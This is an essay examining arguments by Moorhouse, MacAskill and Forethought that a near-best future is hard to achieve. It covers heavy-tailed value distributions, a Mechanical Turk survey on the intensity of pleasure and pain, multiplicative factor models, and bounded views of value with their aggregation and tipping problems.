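The approximation gets rougher as α approaches 1, because a few draws then dominate the average. At 1 or below, the distribution has no finite average. Still, if two people both assume a power law but one uses an exponent of 3 and the other 1.1, their estimates of the captured share can differ by a factor of several hundred.

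By the same formula, the captured share falls as technology widens the options. If α is 2, going from a million goods to a trillion lowers the share from 0.2% to 0.0002%, because the best good gets a thousand times better while the average stays the same. For the share to fall to 10⁻²⁰, there would have to be about 4 × 10⁴⁰ goods if α is 2, or 10²³ if α is 1.1, and people would have to spread their resources evenly over all of them.

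Nobody would spread all their resources evenly. If people put 1% into the best good and spread the rest evenly over the original million, the captured share is about 2.5% for an exponent of 3, 1.2% for an exponent of 2, and 1.0% for an exponent of 1.1. The exponent therefore makes little difference once a small fraction of resources goes to the best good.

One reason to doubt that a smooth curve describes the uses of resources people will actually choose, according to Forethought, is that some people will try to do as much good as they can, which adds a lump of probability at the top of the distribution. A much smaller number may try to do as much harm as they can, which would add another at the bottom. Some uses are also worse than nothing, which an ordinary Pareto distribution doesn't allow.

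### Reports of extreme experiences

The most direct evidence for heavy tails comes from people's accounts of their own pleasures and pains. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, argue that the most intense human experiences are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, paying each $1.75. They discarded 13 of the 110 responses because these seemed to come from bots or from people who weren't answering seriously.

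The participants named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences and rated each from 0 to 10. They then wrote down how many times as intense the top experience was as the second. These are the results for the 77 people in each group whose answers were clear and consistent.

| | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Middle half of the answers | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 5 |
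| Highest ratio | 99 | 50 |

The researchers had already removed six ratios of 100 or more, in case people meant them figuratively. Six or seven doublings span a hundredfold range, so Gómez-Emilsson and Percy see a median ratio of 2 as support for their claim. They also simulated people whose experiences followed either a normal distribution (a bell curve) or a lognormal one, which has a heavier tail. The lognormal simulations matched the answers better at almost every point.

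If the intensity of experiences followed a Pareto distribution, we could estimate its exponent α from the survey. The chance that someone's best experience is more than r times as intense as their second best would be r^(−α), no matter how many experiences they had had. A median ratio of 2 would then imply an exponent of 1. With that exponent, a quarter of people would report a ratio above 4, which is close to the 3.5 and 5 in the table. Taken at face value, the survey points to a heavier tail than any in the Pareto calculation.

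But the same exponent has consequences that are hard to believe. If the intensity of people's pleasant days followed this distribution, the best of 10,000 days would typically be about 5,000 times as intense as the median day. Someone who cared only about pleasure should then give up nearly fourteen years of ordinary days to keep that one. Few people seem to feel that way about their wedding or the birth of a child. Either the distribution is lighter than the answers suggest, or people don't use phrases like "twice as intense" very literally.

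Between 86% and 88% of participants stated a ratio larger than their own ratings out of 10 implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy conclude that rating scales squash together experiences near the top. They may be right, but people could equally have exaggerated the numbers they wrote freely. About one in six of the 77 had rated their second most intense experience above their most intense one, so not everyone was comparing carefully.

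In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, an earlier account of the same survey, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) admits a lack of scientific rigour. The questions did not say whether an "experience" meant a minute or a month, or whether to consider physical or emotional pain. The 2023 paper describes the participants as having a master's qualification, but according to the earlier account, "Masters" is a status Mechanical Turk gives to workers with a good record. Gómez-Emilsson required it for 90 of the 110 responses.

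Famous writers have made much stronger claims than the survey's participants. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that for a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic seizure, one could give up ten years of one's life. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who quote both, doubt that either man would have made the trade.

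Research on perception offers some evidence against the idea that a few experiences are worth vastly more than the rest. Under the Weber–Fechner law, the perceived strength of a light, sound or weight grows with the logarithm of its physical strength, so each doubling adds the same amount. If pleasure works similarly, making people feel moderately better would take an enormous increase in whatever causes the pleasure. Forethought points out that this pattern could hold within each kind of experience but not across kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, and both may be far better than eating ice cream. Gómez-Emilsson goes further and suggests that intense experiences really do differ enormously, but that people notice only proportional differences between them.

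Choices between gambles may be more informative, since they show what people would give up. Forethought proposes a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life so far, and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible and otherwise ten years that are neutral overall. Someone who prefers the guarantee and cares only about the quality of the experience thinks the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as their own best moments. The guarantee seems better to most of us, or at least not clearly worse, but that may just be because we are bad at imagining the alternative.

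### Cost-effectiveness and the range of possible minds

Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that heavy tails are common elsewhere, including in wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers. The closest analogy to moral value is probably global health, where the philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2013 that donors have a moral duty to consider cost-effectiveness. They cite his work as evidence that the good a given sum can do has a heavy-tailed distribution across health programmes. If the same is true of ways to use a galaxy, choosing a use without regard to its value will usually waste most of the value the galaxy could have provided.

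The analogy is weaker than it looks. Health economists usually compare what different programmes spend to produce the same thing, such as an extra year of healthy life. An advanced civilisation could presumably make each thing it wanted by the most efficient method available. We can't learn whether the things themselves differ enormously in value by comparing malaria nets with surgery. Global health also has an accepted measure of success, so donors who see the comparison can move their money, but people who disagree about whether hedonium is the best use of a galaxy or a pointless one have no such measure.

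Intensity surveys do compare different experiences, but they cover only human brains, which are very similar to one another. Other minds might be capable of much greater pleasure. Evolution had little reason to make our joys as intense as our worst pains, because an animal can die within minutes but can't do anything in that time that would help its descendants nearly as much as its death would harm them. This is a reason to think that pleasure could be more intense than in the best human experiences, but we can't infer from it whether the maximum is ten times higher or a billion times higher. Even two people's experiences are hard to compare. The psychology paper *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain* reports that older methods fail to give valid comparisons across individuals.

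Theories of wellbeing other than hedonism make the question harder still. Engineers might create a being that wants a wonderful life far more strongly than anyone wants an ordinary one. A preference theorist would have to decide whether the being gains far more from a wonderful life than we would, or gains less than we do from an ordinary one. An objective list theorist would have to decide whether the deepest appreciation of the most beautiful object possible is worth more than a thousand ordinary sunsets. It isn't clear what evidence could settle either question.

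Forethought is agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times as good as the average of the other likely uses that do some good. That seems right, because the evidence makes large differences in value quite plausible but doesn't support any particular order of magnitude, let alone 10²⁰.

### What a captured share of 10⁻²⁰ requires

If everything else is worth only a millionth as much as the best use per unit of resources, the value of the sample allocation depends heavily on the small minority that funds the best use.

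| Use | Share of resources | Relative value per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like lives | 0.70 | 0.000001 | 0.0000007 |
| Things kept for their own sake | 0.20 | 0.000001 | 0.0000002 |
| Neglected digital workers | 0.09 | 0.000001 | 0.00000009 |
| The best use | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Captured share | | | 0.01000099 |

The future captures 1% of the possible value, and 99.99% of that comes from the best use. If the minority disappears and its resources go to the other uses, the captured share falls by a factor of 10,000, to one millionth. But as long as the minority remains, it hardly matters how little the other uses are worth. Lowering their value from a millionth to 10⁻²⁰ still leaves the captured share at 1%.

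A heavy tail is therefore not enough to make the captured share as low as 10⁻²⁰. Almost no resources can go to the best use, and no other use can be worth more than about 10⁻²⁰ as much. Forethought estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If people used 100 of them in the best way, the captured share would be 10⁻²⁰. If ten billion people each received an equal part of the universe, and one of them put it to the best use, the captured share would be 10⁻¹⁰, ten billion times too high.

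Majorities might prevent this by banning the best use because they found it disgusting, or by holding a vote on what to do with all the stars and leaving the losers with nothing. In the sample allocation, such a vote would reduce the captured share from 1% to a millionth. How people make decisions could then matter more than any realistic change in how many of them want the best use. Dividing the resources guarantees the minority its share, and trade might increase it.

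Even so, the expected share of value captured could be as low as 10⁻²⁰ only if the minority were almost certain to get nothing. A one in a million chance that 1% of the resources go to the best use would alone add 10⁻⁸ to the expected share, a trillion times more than 10⁻²⁰.

John's own rough guesses also lead to much higher figures. He put the probability that people converge on what he considers the right values at about 2.4 in a million. If convergence secured nearly all the possible value, the expected captured share would be at least that high. He also gave odds of 1 in 30 that committed hedonists who know all the facts end up wanting the same thing, and supposed that 1 in 20 powerful people would become hedonists of this kind. Multiplying the two gives like-minded people 1/600 of all resources in expectation, or about 0.17%. He stressed that he had made the numbers up, but said the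 exercise left him a bit less pessimistic. MacAskill is more hopeful. He once thought the captured share was below 1%, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, then revised his estimate to nearly 10%, and later settled on 5% to 10%.

A defender of 10⁻²⁰ could best reply that almost everyone who tries to fund the best use will miss it. John thinks at most a handful of people share his exact values, because our descendants will have to make extremely fine choices about which computations matter and how much. Two hedonists could agree on every general principle and still fill their galaxies with different things, each nearly worthless by the other's standards.

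The futures researcher Anders Sandberg, whose comments John quotes, is more optimistic about the search. If people keep discovering new kinds of value and these follow a power law, the best one found so far should keep improving. Under the Pareto distribution, a hundred times as many discoveries would typically make the best one 10 times as valuable if α is 2, and about 66 times if α is 1.1. People would still have to recognise the best one, which is difficult if they disagree about how to measure value.

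So the share of the possible value that the future contains depends heavily on how much a near miss is worth. If the 1% who aim for the best use make something a tenth as good, the future contains about 0.1% of the possible value. For the share to be 10⁻²⁰, what they make would have to be worth no more than 10⁻¹⁸ of what they were aiming for.

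## If a good future needs many things to go right at once

A future could lose most of its value without a heavy tail, simply by doing well in most respects and badly in one. A civilisation of happy, free people who are all copies of one another might be a great waste, and so might a richly varied one whose happy citizens can only obey. Moorhouse and MacAskill model this by treating the value of the future as a product. Happiness, freedom, diversity, population size and so on each receive a score between 0 and 1, and the scores multiply:

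value = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N

A product of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed the smallest of them. With five factors, a future that scores 0.8 on every one is worth 0.8⁵, or 0.33. A future that scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth is worth only 0.07, although its average score is 0.74, not much lower than 0.8.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a well-known earlier argument of this kind in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that losing just one important part of human values could leave the future almost worthless. For example, a mind that had all our other values but never got bored might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Yudkowsky worried mainly about machines with the wrong goals. People who direct their own future already get bored, and will continue to unless they alter themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill's model also covers people with fully human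 values who answer some large moral question wrongly. It allows for partial failure too, since a score of 0.5 on one factor halves the value, whereas Yudkowsky described what happens when something is missing altogether.

### The average future and the best feasible one

Suppose there are N independent factors and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so the expected value is 1/2^N. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. The median is lower, at about 0.009, because a minority of high-scoring futures raises the average. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the 75th percentile at 0.034 and the 99.9th at 0.48.

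They value the best feasible future at 0.48, but by their usual definition, the 99.99th percentile, its value is about 0.64. Futures capture roughly 5% of that value on average, or 6.5% if the benchmark is 0.48. With the 0.64 benchmark, only about one future in 160 is mostly-great, and a future that scores 0.8 on every factor barely qualifies. The 5% is close to MacAskill's own estimate but doesn't support it, because the five factors and evenly spread scores are assumptions that weren't based on evidence.

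### Mistakes that nobody would notice

Moorhouse and MacAskill list about a dozen mistakes that could persist in a society whose members are content. They seem right to worry, since slavery and the subjugation of women were normal for most of recorded history, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. Many people also see a moral catastrophe in the present, though they differ on what it is. Cosmopolitans can point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases, opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and defenders of animals to the tens of billions living in misery on farms.

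A society can have the wrong number of people without noticing, because people who never exist can't object. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 10 each or 10 trillion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 1 each. On the total view, the smaller population is worth a tenth as much as the larger. On a critical-level view with the level set at 2, the smaller population is worth 800 billion and the larger is worth minus 10 trillion. The length of lives raises a similar problem. If a life ten times as long is only twice as good, ten short lives are worth five times as much as one long life on the total view, but on a critical-level view each short life might make the world worse.

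People could also settle on the wrong account of wellbeing. An objective list theorist would find little of value in a society of what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. A hedonist might think the same of a society devoted to striving, friendship and art. Everyone in either society could be satisfied, because parents who can design their children can design them to approve of the life they will get.

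The division of space may be harder to correct than either of these, because the first settlers to reach a star system could perhaps hold it permanently. If stars go to whoever arrives first, a few groups might own nearly everything, which would be a large loss if a good future needs a diversity of moral outlooks. Equal shares would avoid that, but many people have no use for a galaxy, and if value grows in proportion to the resources used, every idle galaxy is a loss. Some environmentalists would consider settlement itself a catastrophe and want most of the reachable universe kept as a nature preserve. That preserve would be a catastrophe to someone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock.

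A broadly liberal society might still ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or threaten public order, much as almost every country now bans most recreational drugs. Hedonists would see a ban on intense artificial bliss as a huge loss, while a ban on redesigned minds would be the greatest loss for people who value kinds of understanding that human brains can't reach.

Of the possible mistakes, too much sameness divides moral views most clearly. Suppose one population consists of unique, very happy lives, and another, equally large, consists of identical lives that are each slightly happier. Anyone who judges populations only by how many lives are at each level of wellbeing, and thinks it is better for everyone to be better off, must prefer the identical lives. Someone who values variety might think those lives are together worth little more than one of them.

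Choosing the copies is riskier, though, because we could lose nearly everything if variety matters, whereas choosing variety loses only that tiny amount of happiness per life if it doesn't. Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is often no safe option, meaning one that most reasonable moral views would rate as great. Variety looks fairly safe here, at least if we lose little by making lives different.

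Impatience could be just as expensive. Suppose people discount each successive year by 2%, and can improve next year by one unit at the cost of half a unit in every year from 2300 until a million years from now. They will accept, since the discounted losses come to less than half a unit. Without discounting, the losses are about 500,000 units. (In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version the losses begin in 2250, which is slightly too early: at 2% they would still outweigh the gain.)

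### How many factors there are

A long list of possible mistakes doesn't show that people are as likely to score 0.1 as 0.9 on each factor. Evenly spread scores would make sense for a society that chose its population policy at random. If people think about these questions and usually do well, the expected value is much higher. For example, five independent factors that average 0.9 give an expected value of 0.59.

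The number of factors also depends partly on how we choose to divide them. If we split wellbeing into happiness and understanding, and give each an evenly spread score, we halve the expected value of the future without having learned anything about it. The table shows how strongly the results depend on the number of factors.

| Number of factors | Average value | Value at the 99.99th percentile | Average as a share of the 99.99th percentile |
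|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.0006 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ | 10% |

The recovery in the last row is an artefact of the benchmark. With a hundred factors, even the best future in ten thousand does badly on many of them, and nearly all the expected value comes from even rarer futures. With 200 factors, the average is several hundred thousand times the value at the 99.99th percentile. One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an EA Forum summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument, wondered whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. In this model it can, and the captured share is then no longer a useful measure.

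Another reader there argued that if value depends on a great many factors, then whatever we fix, many others will still be wrong. We might raise the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum to 10⁻⁹, but protecting a world that was otherwise going to get everything right would achieve far more. MacAskill agreed for a hundred factors but not necessarily for five, because with so few there is a reasonable chance that society gets all but one right and that correcting the last one makes a great difference.

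### If the same people get everything right or everything wrong

The factors are probably not independent. A society that reasons carefully about population size is likely to reason carefully about wellbeing too. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill considers the extreme case in which all five scores are always equal. If that shared score, U, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the value of the future is U⁵, which averages 1/6, or about 0.17. That is more than five times the average for independent factors, although no factor's own average has risen. The chance of a mostly-great future rises from about 0.6% to 13%.

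MacAskill draws the uncomfortable conclusion that one decision-maker who settles every important question might be better in expectation than many who each settle one, even if the single decision-maker is somewhat worse at each. In the model, the single decision-maker can be quite a lot worse. Suppose a ruler gets the same score on every question, and that score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.72, so that it averages 0.36 instead of 0.5. The expected value is still about 1/32, the same as with five independent decision-makers.

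MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but urges caution because centralised power has worked out so badly so far. In the 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cited centralising power and hoping the ruler chooses well as a strategy that might maximise the chance of a great future but be worse overall than the alternatives. Shared wisdom would also correlate the factors, without requiring a ruler. Better advice or more honest public debate could improve a society's answers to every question at once.

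Some factors may instead conflict. With fixed resources, a larger population may leave less for each person. If two factors always add up to 1, their product averages 1/6, less than the 1/4 for two independent factors. But their product can never exceed 1/4, because raising one factor lowers the other. The average future therefore captures two thirds of the best feasible value, compared with about a quarter if the factors are independent. Conflicts between goods lower the value of the future but can raise the share of feasible value that it captures.

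### If one good can make up for another

This model's results come mostly from multiplying the five scores. If the scores were averaged instead, the expected value would be 0.5 and the average captured share about 55%. The future with a single score of 0.1 would be worth 0.74 instead of 0.07. In one of many intermediate versions, complete failure on any one factor would remove only half the value, and the expected value would be 0.24 and the average captured share about 29%.

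Moorhouse and MacAskill use two comparisons to support multiplying the factors that make a future good. Wealth is roughly lognormally distributed, as we would expect if it were the product of many factors. And someone whose life goes well in every respect except severe depression or chronic pain may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the most fortunate.

The second comparison is fair, but it supports a milder model. The median life is still worth a good deal, whereas multiplying scores gives almost no value when one of them is near zero. A person's love for their children still has value when that person is in chronic pain. Multiplication is most convincing for scale, at least on a linear view, and less convincing for freedom and diversity, since many people would think a happy world without much variety was still very good.

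It also matters whether a mistake affects the whole future. In the sample allocation, suppose the relative value of human-like lives is the product of five scores, and the other uses keep their values from the original example, where they contribute 0.03 in total.

| Scores for human-like lives | Their average relative value | Captured share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all five factors | 0.33 | 0.26 |
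| 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Half as in the row above, half 0.9 on all five | 0.33 | 0.26 |

If separate communities make their own decisions, a serious mistake in half of them leaves the rest intact. Separation gives less protection against duplicate lives and a bad division of space. A life in one galaxy can be a duplicate because of what people do in another, and space may be divided only once, so a mistake in dividing it could affect every community.

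### Scores below zero

The toy model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, since no score can fall below zero. This omission is serious because people could populate other planets with wild animals that mostly suffer, or punish wrongdoers far too harshly, and the result could be worse than an empty universe.

Allowing negative scores on every factor doesn't work, because two negatives multiply to a positive, so a future that was both miserable and tyrannical could count as good. A more sensible version allows only one factor, the balance of good and bad in people's experiences, to be negative, and uses the others to determine how much that balance counts. If this factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.2 and 1, and the other four stay between 0 and 1, a sixth of futures are worse than nothing and the expected value drops from 0.031 to 0.025. If it ranges from −1 to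 1, half of futures are worse than nothing and the expected value is zero.

Raising the score on another factor can then make the future worse. Doubling the population of a world with more bad than good in it, for example, makes that world twice as bad. The case for a single decision-maker also weakens, because a ruler who gets everything wrong could do much worse than waste the universe.

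## If value has an upper limit

On a bounded view, there is a fixed limit to how good any possible world can be, however large it is and however well people use it. This seems to make a great future much easier to reach, because one star system of happy people might already achieve most of the possible value. Whether it is easier depends on what the limit applies to and how the view combines good things with bad ones.

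### Why people accept a limit

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice that makes linear views look extreme. One option guarantees a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people. The other gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise leads to extinction. On a linear view, a utopia confined to one of the 10²² star systems within reach has roughly 10⁻²² of the possible value. The gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵, or 10¹⁷ times as much. Many people find it absurd to rank the gamble higher.

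Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, gives a harsher example. On the total view, a billion galaxies of bliss for certain is worse than a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering, provided the remaining 0.00001% leads to a good enough outcome. If a galaxy of suffering is as bad as a galaxy of bliss is good, that outcome would need about 10²⁵ galaxies of bliss. Humanity could never reach that many galaxies, so nobody will face this exact choice, but the 0.001% gamble fits easily within the reachable universe.

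An upper limit removes both results. A simple curve with a limit of 1 is

f(n) = n/(n + 1)

where n is the number of star systems' worth of good things. If common-sense utopia counts as one star system's worth, it scores 1/2. Nine star systems score 0.9 and 99 score 0.99, while all 10²² fall short of the limit by only 10⁻²². The guaranteed utopia is then worth 0.5 and the gamble about 0.00001. A curve that flattened but kept rising forever wouldn't solve the problem, since a large enough prize could still outweigh any guarantee.

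The limit has a drawback, though. A civilisation with a thousand star systems already scores 0.999. If trying to settle all the others carried more than about a one in a thousand risk of extinction, the civilisation would be better off, on this curve, staying where it is. Success would bring ten billion billion times as many happy lives but raise the score by only about 0.001.

### A limit on the value of the whole universe

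Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural limit is on the total value of everything that exists. The whole universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and it may contain a vast number of other civilisations. If it does, any value humanity creates is added to the value that exists elsewhere.

Suppose the rest of the universe contains N star systems' worth of good. If humanity adds n more, the total value rises by

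f(N + n) − f(N) = n / [(N + 1)(N + n + 1)]

When N is much larger than n, the denominator hardly changes as n grows, so the gain is nearly proportional to n. Humanity can move the total only a tiny distance along the curve, where the curve is almost straight. The table compares the gain from using some of the reachable star systems well with the gain from using all of them well.

| Good elsewhere, in star systems' worth | Gain from half of the reachable systems | Gain from one system |
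|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00001 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.99 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10²² | 0.67 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 10²⁴ | 0.50 | 10⁻²² |

With only 100,000 star systems' worth of good elsewhere, the guaranteed utopia is no longer better than the 0.001% gamble. By the last row, humanity can't get noticeably closer to the limit, so the view behaves like a linear one and is just as demanding about how people use their resources.

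Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove similar results for several views on which the value of a world is not a sum of separate contributions. One is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average wellbeing. Suppose there are ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. On this view, raising them is better however many people we could create. But if there is also an enormous population that our choice doesn't affect, with an average wellbeing of 1, then creating more than 20 billion new people is better, because the number of new people now matters almost as much as it would on an additive view.

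Tarsney and Thomas argue that the unaffected population is plausibly orders of magnitude larger than any population humanity could influence. Nobody has observed these distant beings, so the claim rests on cosmology and on guesses about how often life arises. Their proofs cover only finite worlds. If the universe contains infinitely many good lives and few bad ones, its value may already be at the limit, and nothing humanity does could raise it. A universe-wide limit would then give people no reason to prefer a great future to a mediocre one, which is a worse problem than being demanding.

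### A limit on the difference humanity makes

Applying the limit only to humanity's own contribution avoids this problem. On this view, we compare the world with how it would have been without humanity and apply f to the difference. Common-sense utopia then scores 0.5 however many distant civilisations there are.

The main objection is that these views can reject an option that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given level of goodness. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin toss. The numbers below give the total goodness of the world, measured in star systems' worth, and x is any positive amount.

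| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A gives even chances of 10 and 20, while option B gives even chances of 10 and something above 20. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level, and only B can exceed 20, so philosophers say that B stochastically dominates A. Anyone who simply wants the world to be as good as possible should choose B.

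But the results are quite different if we score the difference each option makes. A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it scores 10/11, or 0.91. B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails, so its expected score is half of (20 + x)/(21 + x), which is always below 0.5. On the bounded view, A is better even if x is the value of a billion galaxies. Under a milder aversion to risk, such as scoring the square root of the difference made, B would be better once x exceeded 20.

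Several agents who reason this way can also do less good together than they could have. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does some harm. A risky project saves four lives or none, and if both men choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. Suppose the harm is as bad as losing one life, and each man applies f to the net number of lives he saves. The safe project then scores 1/2, and the risky one has an expected score of half of 4/5, or 0.4. Both men therefore choose safe projects, for a total net gain of two lives, although two risky projects would certainly have saved four. Two distant civilisations could lose half of the possible good in the same way.

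Greaves and colleagues do not claim that such preferences are immoral, only that they don't express pure benevolence. A defender could also point out that the coin example needs a link between humanity's success and what happens elsewhere. Most events in distant galaxies have no such link, but basic facts about value could. For example, if a certain kind of digital mind turns out to be conscious, humanity's digital minds and those of distant civilisations may both be valuable. The objection therefore seems strong against using the limit to say which worlds are better, though someone might still care especially about what humanity achieves.

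### Whether goods and bads cancel out before the limit applies

Few futures will contain only good things, so a bounded view also needs a way to count the bad ones. Let g be the number of star systems' worth of goods and b the number of star systems' worth of bads, with f(−n) = −f(n). There are two ways to combine them:

- Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the limit, which gives f(g − b).
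- Separate aggregation applies the limit to the goods and the bads on their own, which gives f(g) − f(b).

Suppose the neglected digital workers in the sample allocation suffer, and their 9% of resources does as much harm as an equal amount does good elsewhere. Then g is 9.1 × 10²¹ and b is 9 × 10²⁰. Under joint aggregation, the net good is 8.2 × 10²¹ star systems' worth, which scores almost exactly 1. Under separate aggregation, the goods and the bads are each extremely close to their own limits, so they nearly cancel, and the future scores about 10⁻²¹.

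Far smaller amounts of bads also make a large difference. The next table assumes that people put everything else to good use.

| Bads, in star systems' worth | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 9 × 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 10⁻²¹ |

If goods and bads are aggregated separately, a single star system of bads lowers the future's value by half of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the future is not mostly-great if even one part in 10²² of the resources produces harm instead of good. If every star supports a hundred billion people, there are 10³³ people altogether. About 11 billion miserable lives among them, not many more than the number of people alive today, would keep the future from being near-best.

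We get this result because we drew the curve so that one star system of good things has half the maximum possible value, and then applied the same curve to bad things. Anyone who thinks one utopia is nearly as good as a universe full of them has to accept that one dystopia is nearly as bad as a universe full of dystopias, unless they treat good and bad things differently.

Under joint aggregation, by contrast, even enormous differences in value between uses of resources matter very little, because people have so many resources that they can make up for using them poorly. For example, a future with a captured share of 10⁻²⁰ on a linear view is equivalent to putting 100 star systems to the best use, so it scores 100/101, or 0.99. But the goods must still exceed the bads, and that isn't guaranteed even in the sample allocation. If human-like lives and the things kept for their own sake are worth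 only a millionth as much as the best use, while the workers' suffering is as bad as the best use is good, the bads outweigh the goods by nine to one, and the future scores almost exactly −1.

### The tipping problem

The problem with joint aggregation is that a tiny change in the balance of goods and bads can greatly change the value of a vast future. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to offset them, so that the future has zero value overall. On the curve used here, adding a common-sense utopia around one more star raises the score from 0 to 0.5. Adding nine instead raises it to 0.9, although almost everything else in the universe is unchanged.

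A small change can also turn one of the worst possible scores into one of the best. Suppose a future has 10²² star systems, and its bads exceed its goods by nine star systems' worth. It scores −0.9. Converting nine star systems from bad to good puts the goods ahead by nine and raises the score to 0.9.

A defender could reply that such close balances are extremely unlikely. In almost every large future, either goods or bads will be ahead by far more than nine star systems' worth, so the score will be very close to 1 or −1. The expected value is then roughly the probability that goods are ahead minus the probability that bads are. If those probabilities are 90% and 10%, the expected value is about 0.8. This rule is workable, but it gives the same score to a universe of nearly unmixed joy and a universe in which 49% of the resources produce misery. People who care about how much misery there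 is may find that harder to accept than the jump.

### Whether there is also a lower limit

Both methods also have trouble with very bad worlds. Suppose a world has no goods and already contains 10²⁰ star systems of misery. Under separate aggregation, filling every other reachable star system with misery would lower the world's score by only about 10⁻²⁰, while adding one happy person, counted as a hundred-billionth of a utopia, would raise it by about 10⁻¹¹. Doing both would therefore count as an improvement.

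Joint aggregation leads to reckless gambles instead. A world with 10²⁰ star systems of net misery scores almost −1. A coin flip that would either add enough goods to bring the score up to zero or make the world any number of times worse would have an expected score of about −0.5, so it would count as a great improvement.

Removing the lower limit solves this problem, but then even a tiny chance of a bad future can make extinction the better outcome. Suppose the score for a net bad future is simply −n, while good futures still can't exceed 1. A one in a billion billion chance that the bads exceed the goods by a tenth of all resources would lower the expected score by 1,000, and no chance of a good future could make up for that. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that extinction might not be better if aliens would settle the region in humanity's absence and be more likely to make it terrible.

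In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill proposes giving each kind of experience its own limit. The first few instances of an experience add nearly their full value, and near-duplicates add less and less. Good and bad experiences have separate limits. As a simplified example, suppose there are a thousand equally important kinds of good experience and a thousand kinds of bad, and each kind can change the score by at most 0.001. If people fill 700 of the good kinds and the neglected workers suffer in ten different ways, the score is 0.69, however many workers there are. A universe containing only identical blissful experiences scores 0.001.

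This softens the problem of the single bad star system, because suffering of one kind can no longer cancel every kind of good. It also makes distant civilisations less important, since their experiences affect the value of human ones only if the two are very similar. But in an enormous universe, nearly every kind of experience may already have occurred many times. Additional suffering of a familiar kind also still barely lowers the score. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that, once the relevant kinds of bliss and torment had reached their limits, it could be good to move infinitely many people from bliss to torment so that one person could eat an M&M. In his draft, MacAskill admits that the implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept, but he thinks any view that avoids extreme gambles will have similar ones.

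### How many views make a great future easy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if it rates a wide range of futures as close to the best, and "fussy" if it rates few futures that way. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

| View | What a mostly-great future requires |
|---|---|
| Linear, with no limit | Most resources, used in nearly the best way |
| Limit on the whole universe, with much value elsewhere | Almost the same as a linear view |
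| Very high limit on humanity's difference | Almost the same as a linear view |
| Low limit on humanity's difference, separate aggregation | Almost no bads anywhere |
| Low limit on humanity's difference, joint aggregation | More goods than bads |

Only the view in the last row makes a great future easy to achieve, and views of that kind face both the coin-toss objection and the tipping problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think the correct view is unlikely to be easygoing. They have a good case against hoping that a limit will remove the problem. However, the number of rows is weak evidence of how probable each view is, because a view can be one narrow possibility among many and still best fit what people believe after reflection. Every view in the table also has serious problems, including the linear view, which made a limit attractive in the first place because it ranks near-certain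 extinction above utopia.

The table might not hold even for linear views. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a utilitarian who tries to maximise the chance of creating infinite value. This person would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would be less useful than the last. A great future still wouldn't be easy to reach, because people would have to devote themselves to a very unusual goal.

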